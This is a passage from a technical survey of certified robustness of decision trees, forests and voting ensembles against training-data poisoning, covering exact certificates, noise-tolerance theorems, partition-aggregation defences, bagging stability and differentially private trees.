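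The result depends on which labels are assumed to be unreliable. When Meyer and colleagues allowed flips only among Black defendants with a positive label, to represent excessive policing, the rate was about 50 per cent for every group at a budget of 0.4 per cent. At budgets of 1.1 per cent or more, it was 32.9 per cent for White defendants and zero for Black defendants. When they instead allowed flips only among White defendants with a negative label, to represent too little policing, the gap almost disappeared and Black men had the highest rate. Both assumptions describe unequal policing, and the data alone can't show which is right. If an analyst picks the wrong one, the proof is still valid, but it covers the wrong set of alternative datasets.

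### Searching for attacks as well as proofs

The random search, which tried 10,000 alterations per test case, also shows how many predictions remain undecided. At a budget of 0.5 per cent flips on COMPAS, Meyer and colleagues had proofs for 9.3 per cent of test cases and found a successful alteration for 4 per cent, leaving 86.7 per cent undecided. At 3 per cent, they had no proofs and found successful alterations for 32 per cent, leaving 68 per cent undecided.

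Random flips are a weak attack, so a better search would probably resolve many of these cases. One could adapt Timber's method, which retrains only the affected sub-tree, by scoring each flip on how close it brings one prediction to changing. Any successful set of flips would prove that the prediction is not robust. The size of that set would be an upper limit on r, the smallest number of alterations that changes the prediction, while Antidote supplies the lower limit.

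Work on other kinds of model already combines the two. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) presents a method for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict the most common label among the training points closest to the input. The method tries to prove robustness and also searches for a poisoned set that would refute it. Gupta and colleagues bound r from both sides for linear classifiers under label flips. They prove that finding r exactly is NP-complete, so no efficient method for all cases is known. They obtain the lower bound by dividing the data into parts and solving the smaller problem on each.

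### Exact answers for small models

Sosnin and colleagues accept the extra computation that an exact answer requires. They work on models trained by gradient steps, which repeatedly adjust numerical weights to reduce the model's errors. Like Antidote, earlier certificates for such models calculate a range that is sure to contain the true result. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), for example, bounds the region the weights could reach after training on any allowed dataset. These bounds are valid, but they may become too wide to guarantee anything.

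Sosnin and colleagues instead write the attack, the training and the test as one mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each training point i has a variable sᵢ that is 1 if the attacker alters the point and 0 otherwise, with

Σ sᵢ ≤ n

If sᵢ is 0, the point keeps its original features and label. The weights after each training step are variables too. A constraint ties them to the weights before that step:

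θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − (α / |Bₜ|) Σ gᵢ(θₜ₋₁)

Here Bₜ is the batch of points used in step t, α is the learning rate, the sum is over the points in the batch, and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on point i after any alteration. Further constraints define the predictions in terms of the final weights, and the solver searches for the alterations that cause the most errors on the test set.

The variables sᵢ appear in every training step, so the same alterations apply throughout. Antidote does not enforce this consistency when it allows the full budget again after each split.

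The solver divides the problem into branches, for instance by fixing sᵢ at 0 in one and 1 in the other. It calculates an upper limit on the damage in each branch and drops the branch if that limit is no higher than the damage from the best attack found so far. Every complete solution is a working attack, and the highest limit among the remaining branches is a certificate that no attack can do more damage. When the best attack's damage equals this limit, the solver has proved that the attack is the worst possible. If the solver runs out of time first, the limit is still valid.

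Sosnin and colleagues also wrote a search that makes small changes to the best attack so far, retrains the model and passes any stronger attack to the solver. Finding a strong attack early lets the solver drop more branches of its search.

Every model in the experiments was a single linear layer, trained on only 80 flowers, 320 diabetes patients or 100 artificial points in two interlocking half-moons. On the half-moons, the solver proved within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker could flip at most five labels. Up to five flips among 100 points allow about 79 million training sets, compared with 10¹⁷⁴ for Antidote's digits. But the exact method bounds the error on all 40 test points at once, and it also produces the attack. Earlier methods that use ranges could not guarantee an accuracy above 0 per cent in any of these experiments, which Sosnin and colleagues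 attribute to the small datasets.

The certificate also assumes that each altered point replaces the original and that the starting weights and the order of the training points are fixed, so it doesn't cover a run with another random seed. This limitation doesn't apply to tree learners like Antidote's, which have no seed. Training a tree also consists of discrete choices between splits, which whole-number variables could represent, but Sosnin and colleagues don't attempt this.

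### From one tree to a forest

Neither Drews and colleagues nor Meyer and colleagues extend their proofs to random forests or boosted trees. A simple way to start with a forest is to prove results for each tree separately. If these proofs show that eight of a forest's 15 trees will predict yes on every allowed training set, the majority vote will be yes whatever the other seven predict.

Extending the proof to a forest by checking each tree separately has several problems. Bagging can draw the same point more than once, so one poisoned point may count as two or three of the removals allowed for a tree. The proof would have to treat the random draws as fixed, and removing a point must not change which other points each tree receives. The trees in a forest are also usually much deeper than those in these experiments, where the share of proved predictions was already low at depth 3. Finally,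 checking each tree separately assumes the worst case for all of them at once, although the same few alterations may not be able to change every tree's prediction.

Even this approach fails for boosted trees, because the trees don't vote and each one depends on the errors of those before it. An analysis would need a range for the error on every training point, and those ranges would tend to widen with each tree, of which there may be hundreds. The commentary *Beautiful Symbolic Abstractions for Safe and Secure Machine Learning* observes that other kinds of model will need new ways of describing many training runs at once. Certificates for combined models have mostly come from changing how the models are trained, so that each altered point can affect only a few votes.

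## A theorem on how much corruption standard tree learners tolerate

Antidote analyses one prediction at a time and struggles with trees more than a few levels deep. In 2022, Blanc and colleagues proved a more general result about standard learning algorithms, including ID3, C4.5 and CART. If an attacker corrupts a small enough share of the training data, and the clean data meet a certain condition, a large enough tree still has a low average error.

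### Nasty noise and weaker models

The theorem allows for nasty noise, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, define as follows:

1. The adversary draws m examples at random from a fixed distribution, with correct labels.
2. After seeing all of them, the adversary removes some and puts the same number of arbitrary examples in their place.
3. The learner receives the resulting m examples.

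The adversary also knows the distribution, the rule that produces the correct labels and the learning algorithm. The number of replaced examples is random and averages ηm, where η is the noise rate. Blanc and colleagues simplify this by letting the adversary replace any fraction η of the sample. Nasty noise is therefore the replacement budget from the first section, with the added assumption that the clean data are a random sample. That assumption is needed to relate the training data to the error on new inputs.

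An invented example shows how weaker models differ. Ten of 1,000 training points belong to a rare group, all correctly labelled, and the noise rate is 1 per cent. The adversary wants the learner to misclassify this group.

| Noise model | Who picks the points to alter | What can change | Right/wrong labels in the group afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasty noise | The adversary, after seeing the sample | Features and labels | 0/10 |
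| Label-only noise | The adversary, after seeing the sample | Labels | 0/10 |
| Shifted distribution | The adversary, before seeing the sample | Features and labels | 0/about 10 |
| Malicious noise | Chance | Features and labels | About 10/10 |
| Random label noise | Chance | Labels, by random flips | About 10/0 |

In malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985, the adversary can fill the randomly chosen places with anything but can't choose which correct examples disappear. The sample therefore contains ten correct labels beside ten wrong ones, and the learner can detect the conflict. Under nasty noise, the adversary removes the correct labels, so there is no conflict to detect.

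*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to convert any efficient learner that works on every input distribution and tolerates malicious noise into one that tolerates nasty noise at the same rate, with an error higher by roughly η. Removing examples amounts to changing the input distribution, which such a learner can already handle. But if a learner only has to work on one known distribution, the noise rates it can tolerate in the two models may differ by an arbitrarily large factor, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

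Nasty noise also sets a minimum error that no tree learner can get below. Suppose two possible labelling rules differ only on one kind of input, which makes up 2 per cent of the data, and the noise rate η is 1 per cent. Whichever rule is correct, the adversary can relabel half of those examples, so the learner sees the same even mixture of labels. A tree must predict one label for that kind of input, so its error is 2 per cent under one of the two rules. Bshouty and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below 2η, except in trivial cases. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) presents a standard technique for such impossibility proofs, the method of induced distributions, which also makes different truths produce the same data.

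The limit of 2η applies only to models that always give the same answer for the same input, as ordinary trees do. In the example, a model that tossed a coin for the disputed inputs would have an error of 1 per cent under either rule. Blanc (2026) proves in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that the best possible error for randomised predictions is 3η/2 in general, and η if the learner knows the distribution of inputs.

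### A useful split at every node

No learner can do well if the features have nothing to do with the labels. The theorem therefore assumes that every node has at least one test that is slightly informative. For a test h, let h(x) be 1 if x passes and 0 if it fails, and let y be 1 for yes and 0 for no. The test has advantage γ at a node if

|Cov(h(x), y)| ≥ γ · Var(y)

Cov and Var are the covariance and variance among the inputs that reach the node. Equivalently, the share of yes points that pass the test must differ by at least γ from the share of no points that pass. With γ = 0.1, a test qualifies if 55 per cent of the yes points pass and 45 per cent of the no points do. (Blanc and colleagues describe this as an error of at most 1/2 − γ when both labels are equally common, but the formula gives 1/2 − γ/2.)

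Such a test must exist on the clean distribution at every node the learner could create, and some simple functions fail this requirement. Suppose the label is yes exactly when two features A and B agree, and all four combinations are equally common. Half of the yes points have A, and so do half of the no points. The same is true of B, so neither feature has any advantage at the root, although a tree with four leaves could classify every input correctly.

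The condition also fails if the features don't fully determine the label. If it held, the theorem would give arbitrarily low error without corruption, which is impossible when two defendants with identical records can have different outcomes. One could treat the unpredictable labels as corruption, but they would then count toward the fraction that the theorem tolerates.

When the condition holds, growing a tree is a form of boosting, which means combining many weak rules, here the splits, into an accurate one. Kearns and Mansour took this view of trees in a 1996 paper that assumed clean data, and Blanc and colleagues extend their analysis to corrupted data. This boosting happens within a single tree, whereas XGBoost and similar programs combine many trees.

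### The theorem and its proof

Let ε be the target error. If η is at most a certain constant times εγ, then with high probability a tree trained on the corrupted sample has an error of at most ε on the clean distribution once it reaches a size of

exp(O(1/γ²ε²))

Here exp(z) means e to the power z, O stands for an unspecified constant factor, and size means the number of leaves. The learner in the theorem splits one leaf at a time, choosing the leaf and test that most reduce the tree's average impurity. The theorem covers both Gini impurity and entropy.

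The proof shows that corruption can shift the measured gain from a good split only slightly, so the tree keeps improving:

1. If the sample is large enough, every average that the learner computes is close to its value under some distribution within η of the clean one. It is therefore enough to prove the theorem for a shifted distribution.
2. On a scale where Gini impurity runs from 0 to 1, a test whose covariance with the label is C lowers the impurity of its node by at least 16C².
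3. Let η′ be the amount by which the distribution at a particular leaf has shifted. This shift changes the variance of the label by at most η′ and the covariance of any test by at most 2η′. Some test at the leaf therefore still has a covariance of at least γ · Var(y) − 3η′.
4. The adversary can concentrate the corruption in a few leaves, but the average of η′ over all the data is at most 2η. The average variance is at least half the tree's error. The average covariance of the best tests is therefore at least γ · error/2 − 6η.
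5. While the error on the corrupted distribution is at least 12η/γ + ε, this average is at least γε/2. Splitting every leaf would then lower the average impurity by at least 16(γε/2)², or 4γ²ε².

The learner splits only one leaf at a time, but if there are s leaves, the best split achieves at least 1/s of that reduction. After t splits, the total reduction is at least

4γ²ε² (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t) ≥ 4γ²ε² ln t

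Average impurity starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0. The error must therefore drop below 12η/γ + ε by the time ln t reaches 1/(4γ²ε²). The required size is exponential because the sum grows so slowly. Moving from the corrupted distribution to the clean one adds at most η to the error, so the final error is below

η + 12η/γ + ε

With γ = 0.1, the corruption adds up to 121η, far above the minimum of 2η for any learner without randomised predictions. Bshouty and colleagues describe an algorithm that gets close to 2η, but it may take far too long to run. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) states that even under malicious noise, no learner can tolerate a noise rate above the order of ε. The tree theorem has an extra factor of γ because tree learners judge splits one at a time, and a small amount of corruption can hide a small advantage.

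### Numbers for a realistic error rate

For γ = 0.1 and a target error of 5 per cent, the tolerated fraction, leaving constants aside, is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5 per cent of the training data. The exponent in the size bound is 1/(0.1² × 0.05²), or 40,000, and e⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ has more than 17,000 digits. A tree cannot have more leaves than training points, so the bound gives no information about trees of practical size.

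The constants in the proof don't help much. They reduce the exponent to 10,000 if there is no corruption, but they also reduce the fraction of corruption tolerated. Guaranteeing an error of 5 per cent requires 121η to be below 0.05, so η must be below about 0.04 per cent. At half that corruption rate, the exponent is 40,000 again. With 0.5 per cent corruption, the proof only guarantees an error below about 65 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

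For a tree with 100 leaves, the argument guarantees a drop in average impurity of only about 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real trees do much better because many of their splits have far more than the minimum advantage. On the Breast Cancer data that Calzavara and colleagues used, a single split was enough for an F1 score of 0.95. But the theorem must also hold for data on which no test ever has more than the minimum advantage. Some such data require very large trees even without corruption, with at least exp(Ω(1/γ²)) leaves, where Ω stands for a constant factor in a lower bound.

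The theorem is more useful for showing how tolerance depends on γ and ε. If the best available splits are half as informative, the guaranteed tolerance also halves. Timber's attacks flipped 1 to 10 per cent of the labels, which is more than the tolerated fraction for these values of γ and ε, so they don't contradict the theorem.

### An adversary that hides every useful feature

Blanc and colleagues also prove that the tolerated fraction cannot be much larger. Once η reaches the order of εγ log(1/ε), an adversary can make some learning problems practically impossible for these algorithms, even though the clean data meet the condition. The two bounds differ only by constants and the factor log(1/ε), which is about 3 for an error of 5 per cent.

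The attack works because the learner considers one feature at a time. In a simplified example, the label is the majority vote of 101 yes/no features, each decided by a fair coin, and the data also contain thousands of irrelevant features. On clean data, each of the 101 features agrees with the label 54 per cent of the time. The adversary replaces 7.4 per cent of the examples with ones in which all 101 features disagree with the label. Each of these features now agrees with the label in 0.926 × 0.54 of the examples, which is half, apart from rounding.

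Every available split now has zero gain, so the learner has to choose arbitrarily. It will probably pick an irrelevant feature, because there are so many of them, and the same problem then arises in both new leaves. This can continue until the learner runs out of irrelevant features. With d features in total, the tree can grow to close to 2ᵈ leaves before it learns anything.

The actual proof replaces the majority vote with a rule that is true if all the features in at least one of several groups are present. This rule makes each feature's correlation with the label very weak, so the adversary can cancel it with less corruption. A theorem about such functions guarantees that, on clean data, some feature keeps enough advantage regardless of the earlier splits.

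The adversary doesn't need to choose which examples to overwrite, so the same attack works under malicious noise. But the planted examples would be easy to spot in the simplified case, since 101 fair coins almost never all land the same way. A learner that looked at several features together might notice them. Blanc and colleagues leave open whether a modified tree learner could escape the lower bound, and whether similar guarantees hold for random forests and XGBoost.

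### Monotone trees

For one class of problems, Blanc and colleagues prove the condition on splits instead of assuming it. The features must be independent yes/no values, and the correct labels must come from a monotone tree, in which changing a feature from no to yes never changes the label from yes to no. If that tree has s leaves, some feature always has an advantage of at least 1/log s, so the learner tolerates corruption up to the order of ε/log s.

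The running time grows polynomially with the number of features d, whereas earlier algorithms that could handle nasty noise took time of order d to the power log s. But the size bound is s to the power (log s)/ε², leaving constants aside. With s = 16 and a target error of 5 per cent, this is 16¹⁶⁰⁰, so the result is again mainly of theoretical interest.

### Low average error in a tree that changes shape

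The proof only requires that some test at some leaf makes enough progress, so an attacker could change every split in the tree without contradicting the theorem. The trees trained on clean and poisoned data would still agree on most inputs, since both have a low average error. But the attacker can choose where they disagree, for example by overwriting every training point in one small leaf, so the theorem doesn't protect an input the attacker chose in advance.

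### Learning when the attacker knows the test input

A separate line of theory studies attackers of this kind. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, let the attacker see both the training set and the test input before replacing up to a fraction η of the training points. In the notation of the first section, they measure error as the probability that

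L(T′)(x) ≠ y for at least one T′ in Δ(T)

An input therefore counts as correct only if its prediction is both right and pointwise robust.

If some rule in the class under study labels every input correctly, the lowest achievable worst-case error is of order dη. Here d is the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The corresponding limit for an untargeted attacker is of order η.

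An example with 100 kinds of input, each of which could have either label, shows where the factor d comes from. One kind is common, and each of the other 99 accounts for 0.1 per cent of the data. The attacker can replace 0.1 per cent of the training points. Without knowing the test input, the attacker can overwrite the examples of about one rare kind, which affects 0.1 per cent of predictions. An attacker who knows the test input can overwrite the examples of that input's kind, so the learner has no evidence about its label and can only guess. This works for every rare input, and rare inputs make up 9.9 per cent of the total.

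The noise-tolerance theorem needs trees with an enormous number of leaves, but a class of trees with more leaves generally has a higher VC dimension, which weakens the best guarantee against a targeted attacker. Hanneke and colleagues also reach the optimal error with a learner they designed for this purpose, not a standard tree algorithm. It provides a certificate with each prediction, and for most inputs the certificate covers about as many replacements as the attacker can make.

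*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) had already shown that learning remains possible if the number of altered points grows more slowly than the dataset. If the number grows in proportion to the dataset, the attacker can potentially drive the expected error to 100 per cent. The paper's experiments with nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network also suggested that methods with high ordinary accuracy might be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning.

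The results are worse when no rule in the class is perfect. Suppose the training data are 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, and the learner predicts the next toss from the majority. Without an attack, it is wrong half the time. Now suppose an attacker knows the next toss and can change 100 of the recorded ones, or 1 per cent of the data. The number of heads usually falls within 100 of 5,000, so the attacker can nearly always make the majority differ from the next toss, and the learner is wrong about 98 per cent of the time. A nearly tied leaf has the same weakness. Hanneke and colleagues prove that for every learner without randomness, there is a learning problem on which an attacker can raise the error to at least twice the best achievable.

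A learner can greatly reduce the damage by predicting heads at random, with a probability that rises gradually with the number of heads. Changing 100 tosses then shifts the probability only a little. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that a randomised learner can keep its error within about √(dη) of that of the best rule in the class, up to constants and logarithmic factors, and that no learner can do better in general. The result holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random numbers before choosing the changes. For the coin, d is 1 and η is 0.01, so the excess error is on the order of 10 percentage points instead of 48. With d = 100 and the same η, √(dη) equals 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

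## Votes among models trained on separate parts of the data

The analysis of a single tree can be too loose to certify a stable prediction. One alternative is to build a model in which no training point can have much influence. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data among many models and combines their predictions by vote. The method works with any deterministic learner, including one that grows deep trees.

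### One point, one vote

The method has three steps:

1. Apply a hash function, a fixed rule that turns data into a number, to each training point. The remainder after dividing that number by k decides which of k parts the point joins.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Show a new input to all k models and predict the label that gets the most votes.

For images, Levine and Feizi's hash adds up the pixel values. The hash must depend only on the point itself, so that inserting or removing a point changes only its own part. The other k − 1 models then train on the same data as before, and their votes stay the same. If the rows of a table were instead assigned in order, with row 1 going to part 1, row 2 to part 2 and so on, one extra row at the top would move every later row to a different part and could change every model.

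One alteration therefore changes at most one vote. At worst that vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has a votes and a rival has b, the winner keeps its lead through any

⌊(a − b − t) / 2⌋

insertions and removals, where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one. With more than two labels, the certificate is the lowest of these numbers over all the rivals.

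Suppose 50 trees vote 38 to 12 to approve a loan. Twelve alterations can at most narrow the vote to 26 to 24, and a thirteenth can tie it at 25 each. The certified number is therefore 13 if ties go to "approve" and 12 if they go to "reject". The true number may be higher, because the calculation assumes that every altered point lands in a different part and changes a vote.

Unlike Antidote's proofs, this certificate requires only counting votes. It also covers past and future insertions, whatever features the new points have. But it applies only to the vote, not to a tree trained on all the data at once.

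The certificate also requires that the models share nothing else that an attacker could alter. Levine and Feizi found that the network code they had adopted rescaled every image with constants calculated from the whole training set, so they changed it to calculate separate constants for each part. Choosing a tree's depth or features from the whole training set would cause the same problem.

### Changed labels

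A changed label normally counts as two alterations, a removal and an insertion. If the hash uses the label as well as the features, the relabelled point may move to a different part, so two models may change their votes. The 38-to-12 vote is then safe against only six changed labels.

If the hash uses only the features, a relabelled point stays in its part and affects only one model. The same vote is then safe against 12 or 13 changed labels, depending on the tie rule. A point whose features change can move to another part, so it still counts as two alterations.

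When only the labels are in doubt, each model can also learn from all the inputs, provided it uses only the labels in its own part. Levine and Feizi tested an extreme version of this on the 13,007 images of ones and sevens that Drews and colleagues also used. They sorted the images into two clusters without using the labels, then counted each label as a vote on which cluster was which digit. The result was 95.5 per cent accurate, and every correct prediction was certified to hold even if 5,952 labels, or 45.8 per cent, were flipped. The task suits this method unusually well, because the two digits separate into clusters without any labels.

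### The first results on images

Levine and Feizi tested the general method with neural networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The median certificate in this table is the number of insertions or removals at which half the test images still have a correct, certified prediction.

| Dataset | Parts | Average images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
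|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

These were the first certificates for individual predictions against the insertion and removal of arbitrary images. They cover insertions and removals amounting to almost 1 per cent of the training data on MNIST, but only nine images out of 50,000 on CIFAR-10.

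A certificate can never exceed k/2, so a large one requires many parts, but more parts leave each model with less data. In the table, 20 images per model are enough for an accurate vote on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, raising the number of parts from 50 to 250 weakens the models so much that the median certificate falls.

### Giving each point to several models

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) presents Finite Aggregation, a method that gives larger certificates without reducing the data per model. It divides the data into kd small parts and uses each part to train d of kd models. Each model is still trained on about 1/k of the data, and an altered point still affects 1/k of the models.

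The improvement comes from knowing how those d models vote. Suppose an altered point belongs to a part that four models use, three of which vote yes and one no. Even if the attacker controls all four, the lead of yes over no can shrink by only six votes, because the fourth model already votes no. Without that information, the calculation would have to allow for eight. In general, altering a point in part j can reduce the lead, as a share of all votes, by at most

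(1/k) × (1 + yesⱼ − noⱼ)

where yesⱼ and noⱼ are the shares of yes and no votes among the models that use part j. To certify r alterations, the method adds up the r largest of these values and checks that the total is smaller than the lead. (An exact tie is enough if yes wins ties.)

On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, the share of test images whose correct prediction was certified against ten alterations rose from 46.4 to 50.3 per cent. The largest gain across the three datasets was 4.8 percentage points. The accuracy of the vote barely changed, but the method required training 1,600 models instead of 50.

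Wang and colleagues also compared certificates for individual predictions with a guarantee for the whole test set. An attacker who can change either of two predictions may be unable to change both at once, so certifying images one by one can understate the guaranteed accuracy. When the original method was used with the CIFAR-10 training data split into 50 parts and one alteration allowed, 67.9 per cent of test images had a correct, certified prediction, while the guaranteed accuracy over the whole test set was 68.8 per cent.

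### Costs on a larger dataset

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the original method on 1.28 million small images in 1,000 categories. Accuracy fell from 52.5 per cent with a single network to 35.9 per cent with a vote among three networks and 18.3 per cent with a vote among 16. These are very large losses for very small certificates, since three voters can certify against at most one alteration and 16 against at most eight.

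Computing time was less of a problem. Wang and Feizi made each network narrower as the number of networks grew, and training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large network. Prediction was slower, taking 78 seconds for 50,000 images instead of 14.

Wang and Feizi suggest a rule of thumb for choosing k, the number of parts: divide the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs to reach the desired accuracy. If a tree needs 200 loan records and a bank has 10,000, the bank can split them into about 50 parts. Voting can make up for some weakness in the individual models, as it did on MNIST, but Wang and Feizi found that it helped little when the vote needed to be highly accurate.

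The vote sometimes resisted attacks far larger than its certificate covered. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor by adding a single black pixel to 1,281 training images and changing their labels. The trigger worked on 67 per cent of test images with one network and on 0.4 per cent with a vote among 16 networks. Each of the 16 had only about 80 poisoned images, which was apparently too few for such a faint trigger. With a black square of 16 by 16 pixels, the attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time against both the single network and the vote. Protection beyond the certificate depends on the attack, so an owner can't rely on it.

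### Getting more from each part

In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that partition-and-vote schemes remain the state of the art for certifying image classifiers against poisoning. They show that these schemes perform poorly when labels are scarce. In a network of linked research papers in seven subject classes, dividing the labels into 281 parts left each model with four labels on average, fewer than the number of classes. Even with 80 parts, accuracy fell to about 40 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for one model that used all the labels.

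To remedy this, they have each model generate extra labels. The model spreads the labels in its part of the data to linked papers, trains on the result, and then adds its most confident predictions as further labels. No model uses labels from another part, so one changed label still affects only one vote. The extra labels substantially improved the certificates on several datasets while keeping accuracy competitive.

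Another improvement drops the assumption that a single label flip is always enough to change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many flips each model's vote can withstand. They then find which votes an attacker would change to alter the ensemble's prediction with the fewest flips.

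Suppose five trees vote 4 to 1 for yes. Changing the outcome requires changing two votes, so the original method certifies the outcome against only one flip. If the four trees that vote yes would need at least 3, 4, 6 and 6 flips to change their votes, an attack needs at least 3 + 4 = 7 flips, and the certificate rises to six. The proofs that Meyer and colleagues developed for single trees could supply these minimums, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues did not test trees.

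On CIFAR-10, this approach with ten parts certified up to 26.5 per cent more label flips for the median image than the original calculation did with 1,000 parts. So a large certificate does not always require many tiny parts. The result covers only changed labels, and it is for idealised neural networks with infinitely wide layers, for which Mohgaonkar and colleagues can calculate the exact number of flips.

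### Ensembles of random forests

Anisetti and colleagues applied the partition-and-vote design to random forests, with 3 to 21 forests voting. They join each point's feature values into one string and hash the string to assign the point to a group. They build each forest's training set by taking points from all the groups in turn, which keeps the sets equal in size and similar in content.

The advantage over one forest on Spambase, described earlier, also appeared on three other datasets. The table shows accuracy after random label flips.

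| Dataset | Training points | Forests | No flips | 10% flipped | 35% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware | 11,607 | 1 | 98.8% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| Android malware | 11,607 | 21 | 97.1% | 97.2% | 96.2% |
| Musk2 | 1,628 | 1 | 91.9% | 88.4% | 69.5% |
| Musk2 | 1,628 | 21 | 88.2% | 89.0% | 81.4% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 864 | 1 | 69.9% | 68.1% | 52.3% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 864 | 21 | 67.6% | 66.2% | 58.3% |

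The benefit was greatest on the malware data, where each of the 21 forests had about 550 training points, compared with 41 on the eye-disease data. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, five forests did better than either one or 21 on all four datasets, so the best number of forests depends on how much noise the owner expects. On a machine with 16 processor cores, the malware ensembles trained in less time than the single forest, which took 3.2 seconds, but they used up to 3.75 gigabytes of memory instead of about one.

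These figures measure accuracy under random flips and are not certificates. A vote among twenty-one forests could certify robustness to at most ten flips, or less than 0.1 per cent of the malware labels. Timber's results on Musk2 showed that voting gives much less protection when the attacker chooses the flips.

The design could still provide certificates against label flips if each forest used a fixed random seed, because which forest a point goes to depends only on its features and the order of the data. It could not provide them against insertions. Points are taken in turn from the groups, so one extra point can shift later points into other forests' training sets, as in the example of the extra row at the top of a table. The malware experiment has a further weakness, because Anisetti and colleagues chose its 1,000 features by how much information they gave about the labels in the pooled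 data. They did this before poisoning the data, but an attacker who acted earlier could have influenced all the forests through that choice.

### Why an ordinary forest has no such certificate

A random forest is already a vote among models, but with the usual bootstrap samples each training point is used to train about 63 per cent of the trees. Suppose all 100 trees in a forest vote yes. A worst-case count must assume that one altered point could change 63 of those votes, leaving 37 for yes and 63 for no, so this argument cannot certify even a unanimous vote. In practice a single point rarely has such an effect, but proving that would require analysing the trees themselves.

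Smaller samples would limit how many models the changed labels reach, even if the samples overlapped. Levine and Feizi give an example with 60,000 images, 50 labels per model and 200 changed labels. If each model drew its labels at random, about 15.4 per cent of the models would receive at least one changed label, compared with at most 16.7 per cent if the data were split into separate parts. Separate parts are only slightly worse by this measure, and they give an exact certificate from a limited number of models. Random samples usually give a certificate that holds only with high probability.

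People who use bagging for accuracy prefer large samples. One standard recommendation is to train each model on half the data, so a single altered point could affect half the votes.

### What bagging does guarantee

Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023) prove in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* that bagging, even with large samples, has the average stability guarantee described in the first section. The guarantee holds for any learner with predictions between 0 and 1, any dataset and any input.

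Let p be the chance that a given point appears in a model's sample. Apart from a tiny correction, the number of points that could each move the average prediction by more than ε if dropped is at most

p / (4(1 − p)ε²)

For bootstrap samples, p is 0.63, so at most 43 points could each move the average by more than 0.1, whether the dataset has a thousand points or a million.

This is because dropping a point has the same effect as discarding every model that used it and averaging the rest. A point can have a large effect only if the models that used it predict very differently from those that didn't. Predictions between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, and this limits the combined effect of all the points, because whether a sample contains one point is almost independent of whether it contains another. As a result, the squares of the individual effects add up to at most p/(4(1 − p)),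 which is 0.43 for the bootstrap.

An attacker may need only one influential point to change a prediction. Soloff and colleagues give the example of a learner that predicts 1 if the input appears in its training data and 0 otherwise. If the input appears there once, the bagged average is 0.63. Dropping that point lowers the average to 0 and changes the predicted label from 1 to 0. This is consistent with the theorem because dropping any other point has no effect.

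They also prove that, without further assumptions about the learner, p is the only limit on the effect of the most influential point. This limit is 0.63 for a forest, but it would be 0.02, the same as one vote in 50, if each model were trained on only a fiftieth of the data. A strong guarantee against the worst single removal therefore requires small samples, with the same loss of accuracy as in the partition method.

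The theorem also describes an average over an unlimited number of models. A finite forest would need roughly as many trees as training points to get nearly the same guarantee, which Soloff and colleagues call unrealistic in most cases. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the result from one dropped point to several, for predictions on new inputs.

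Random forests also consider only a random subset of features at each split. Ma and Sun (2026), in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, prove that this makes predictions less sensitive, on average, to the loss of one feature, and that the guarantee is stronger when each split considers fewer features. This helps if, for example, a hospital stops recording a blood test, but it does not protect against false patient records.

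## Decision trees trained with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits a training point's influence on a single tree by making the training partly random, whereas Deep Partition Aggregation limits it by giving the point to only one of many models. Computer scientists developed differential privacy to protect the people whose records are in a dataset, but Ma, Zhu and Hsu proved in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) that it also limits what a poisoner can achieve. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning*, by Daniël Vos and colleagues, applies their result to trees trained with a new algorithm, PrivaTree.

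### What one record can change

A randomised learning algorithm M can produce different trees from the same data. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets T and T′ that differ by one record and any collection S of trees,

Pr[M(T′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(T) ∈ S]

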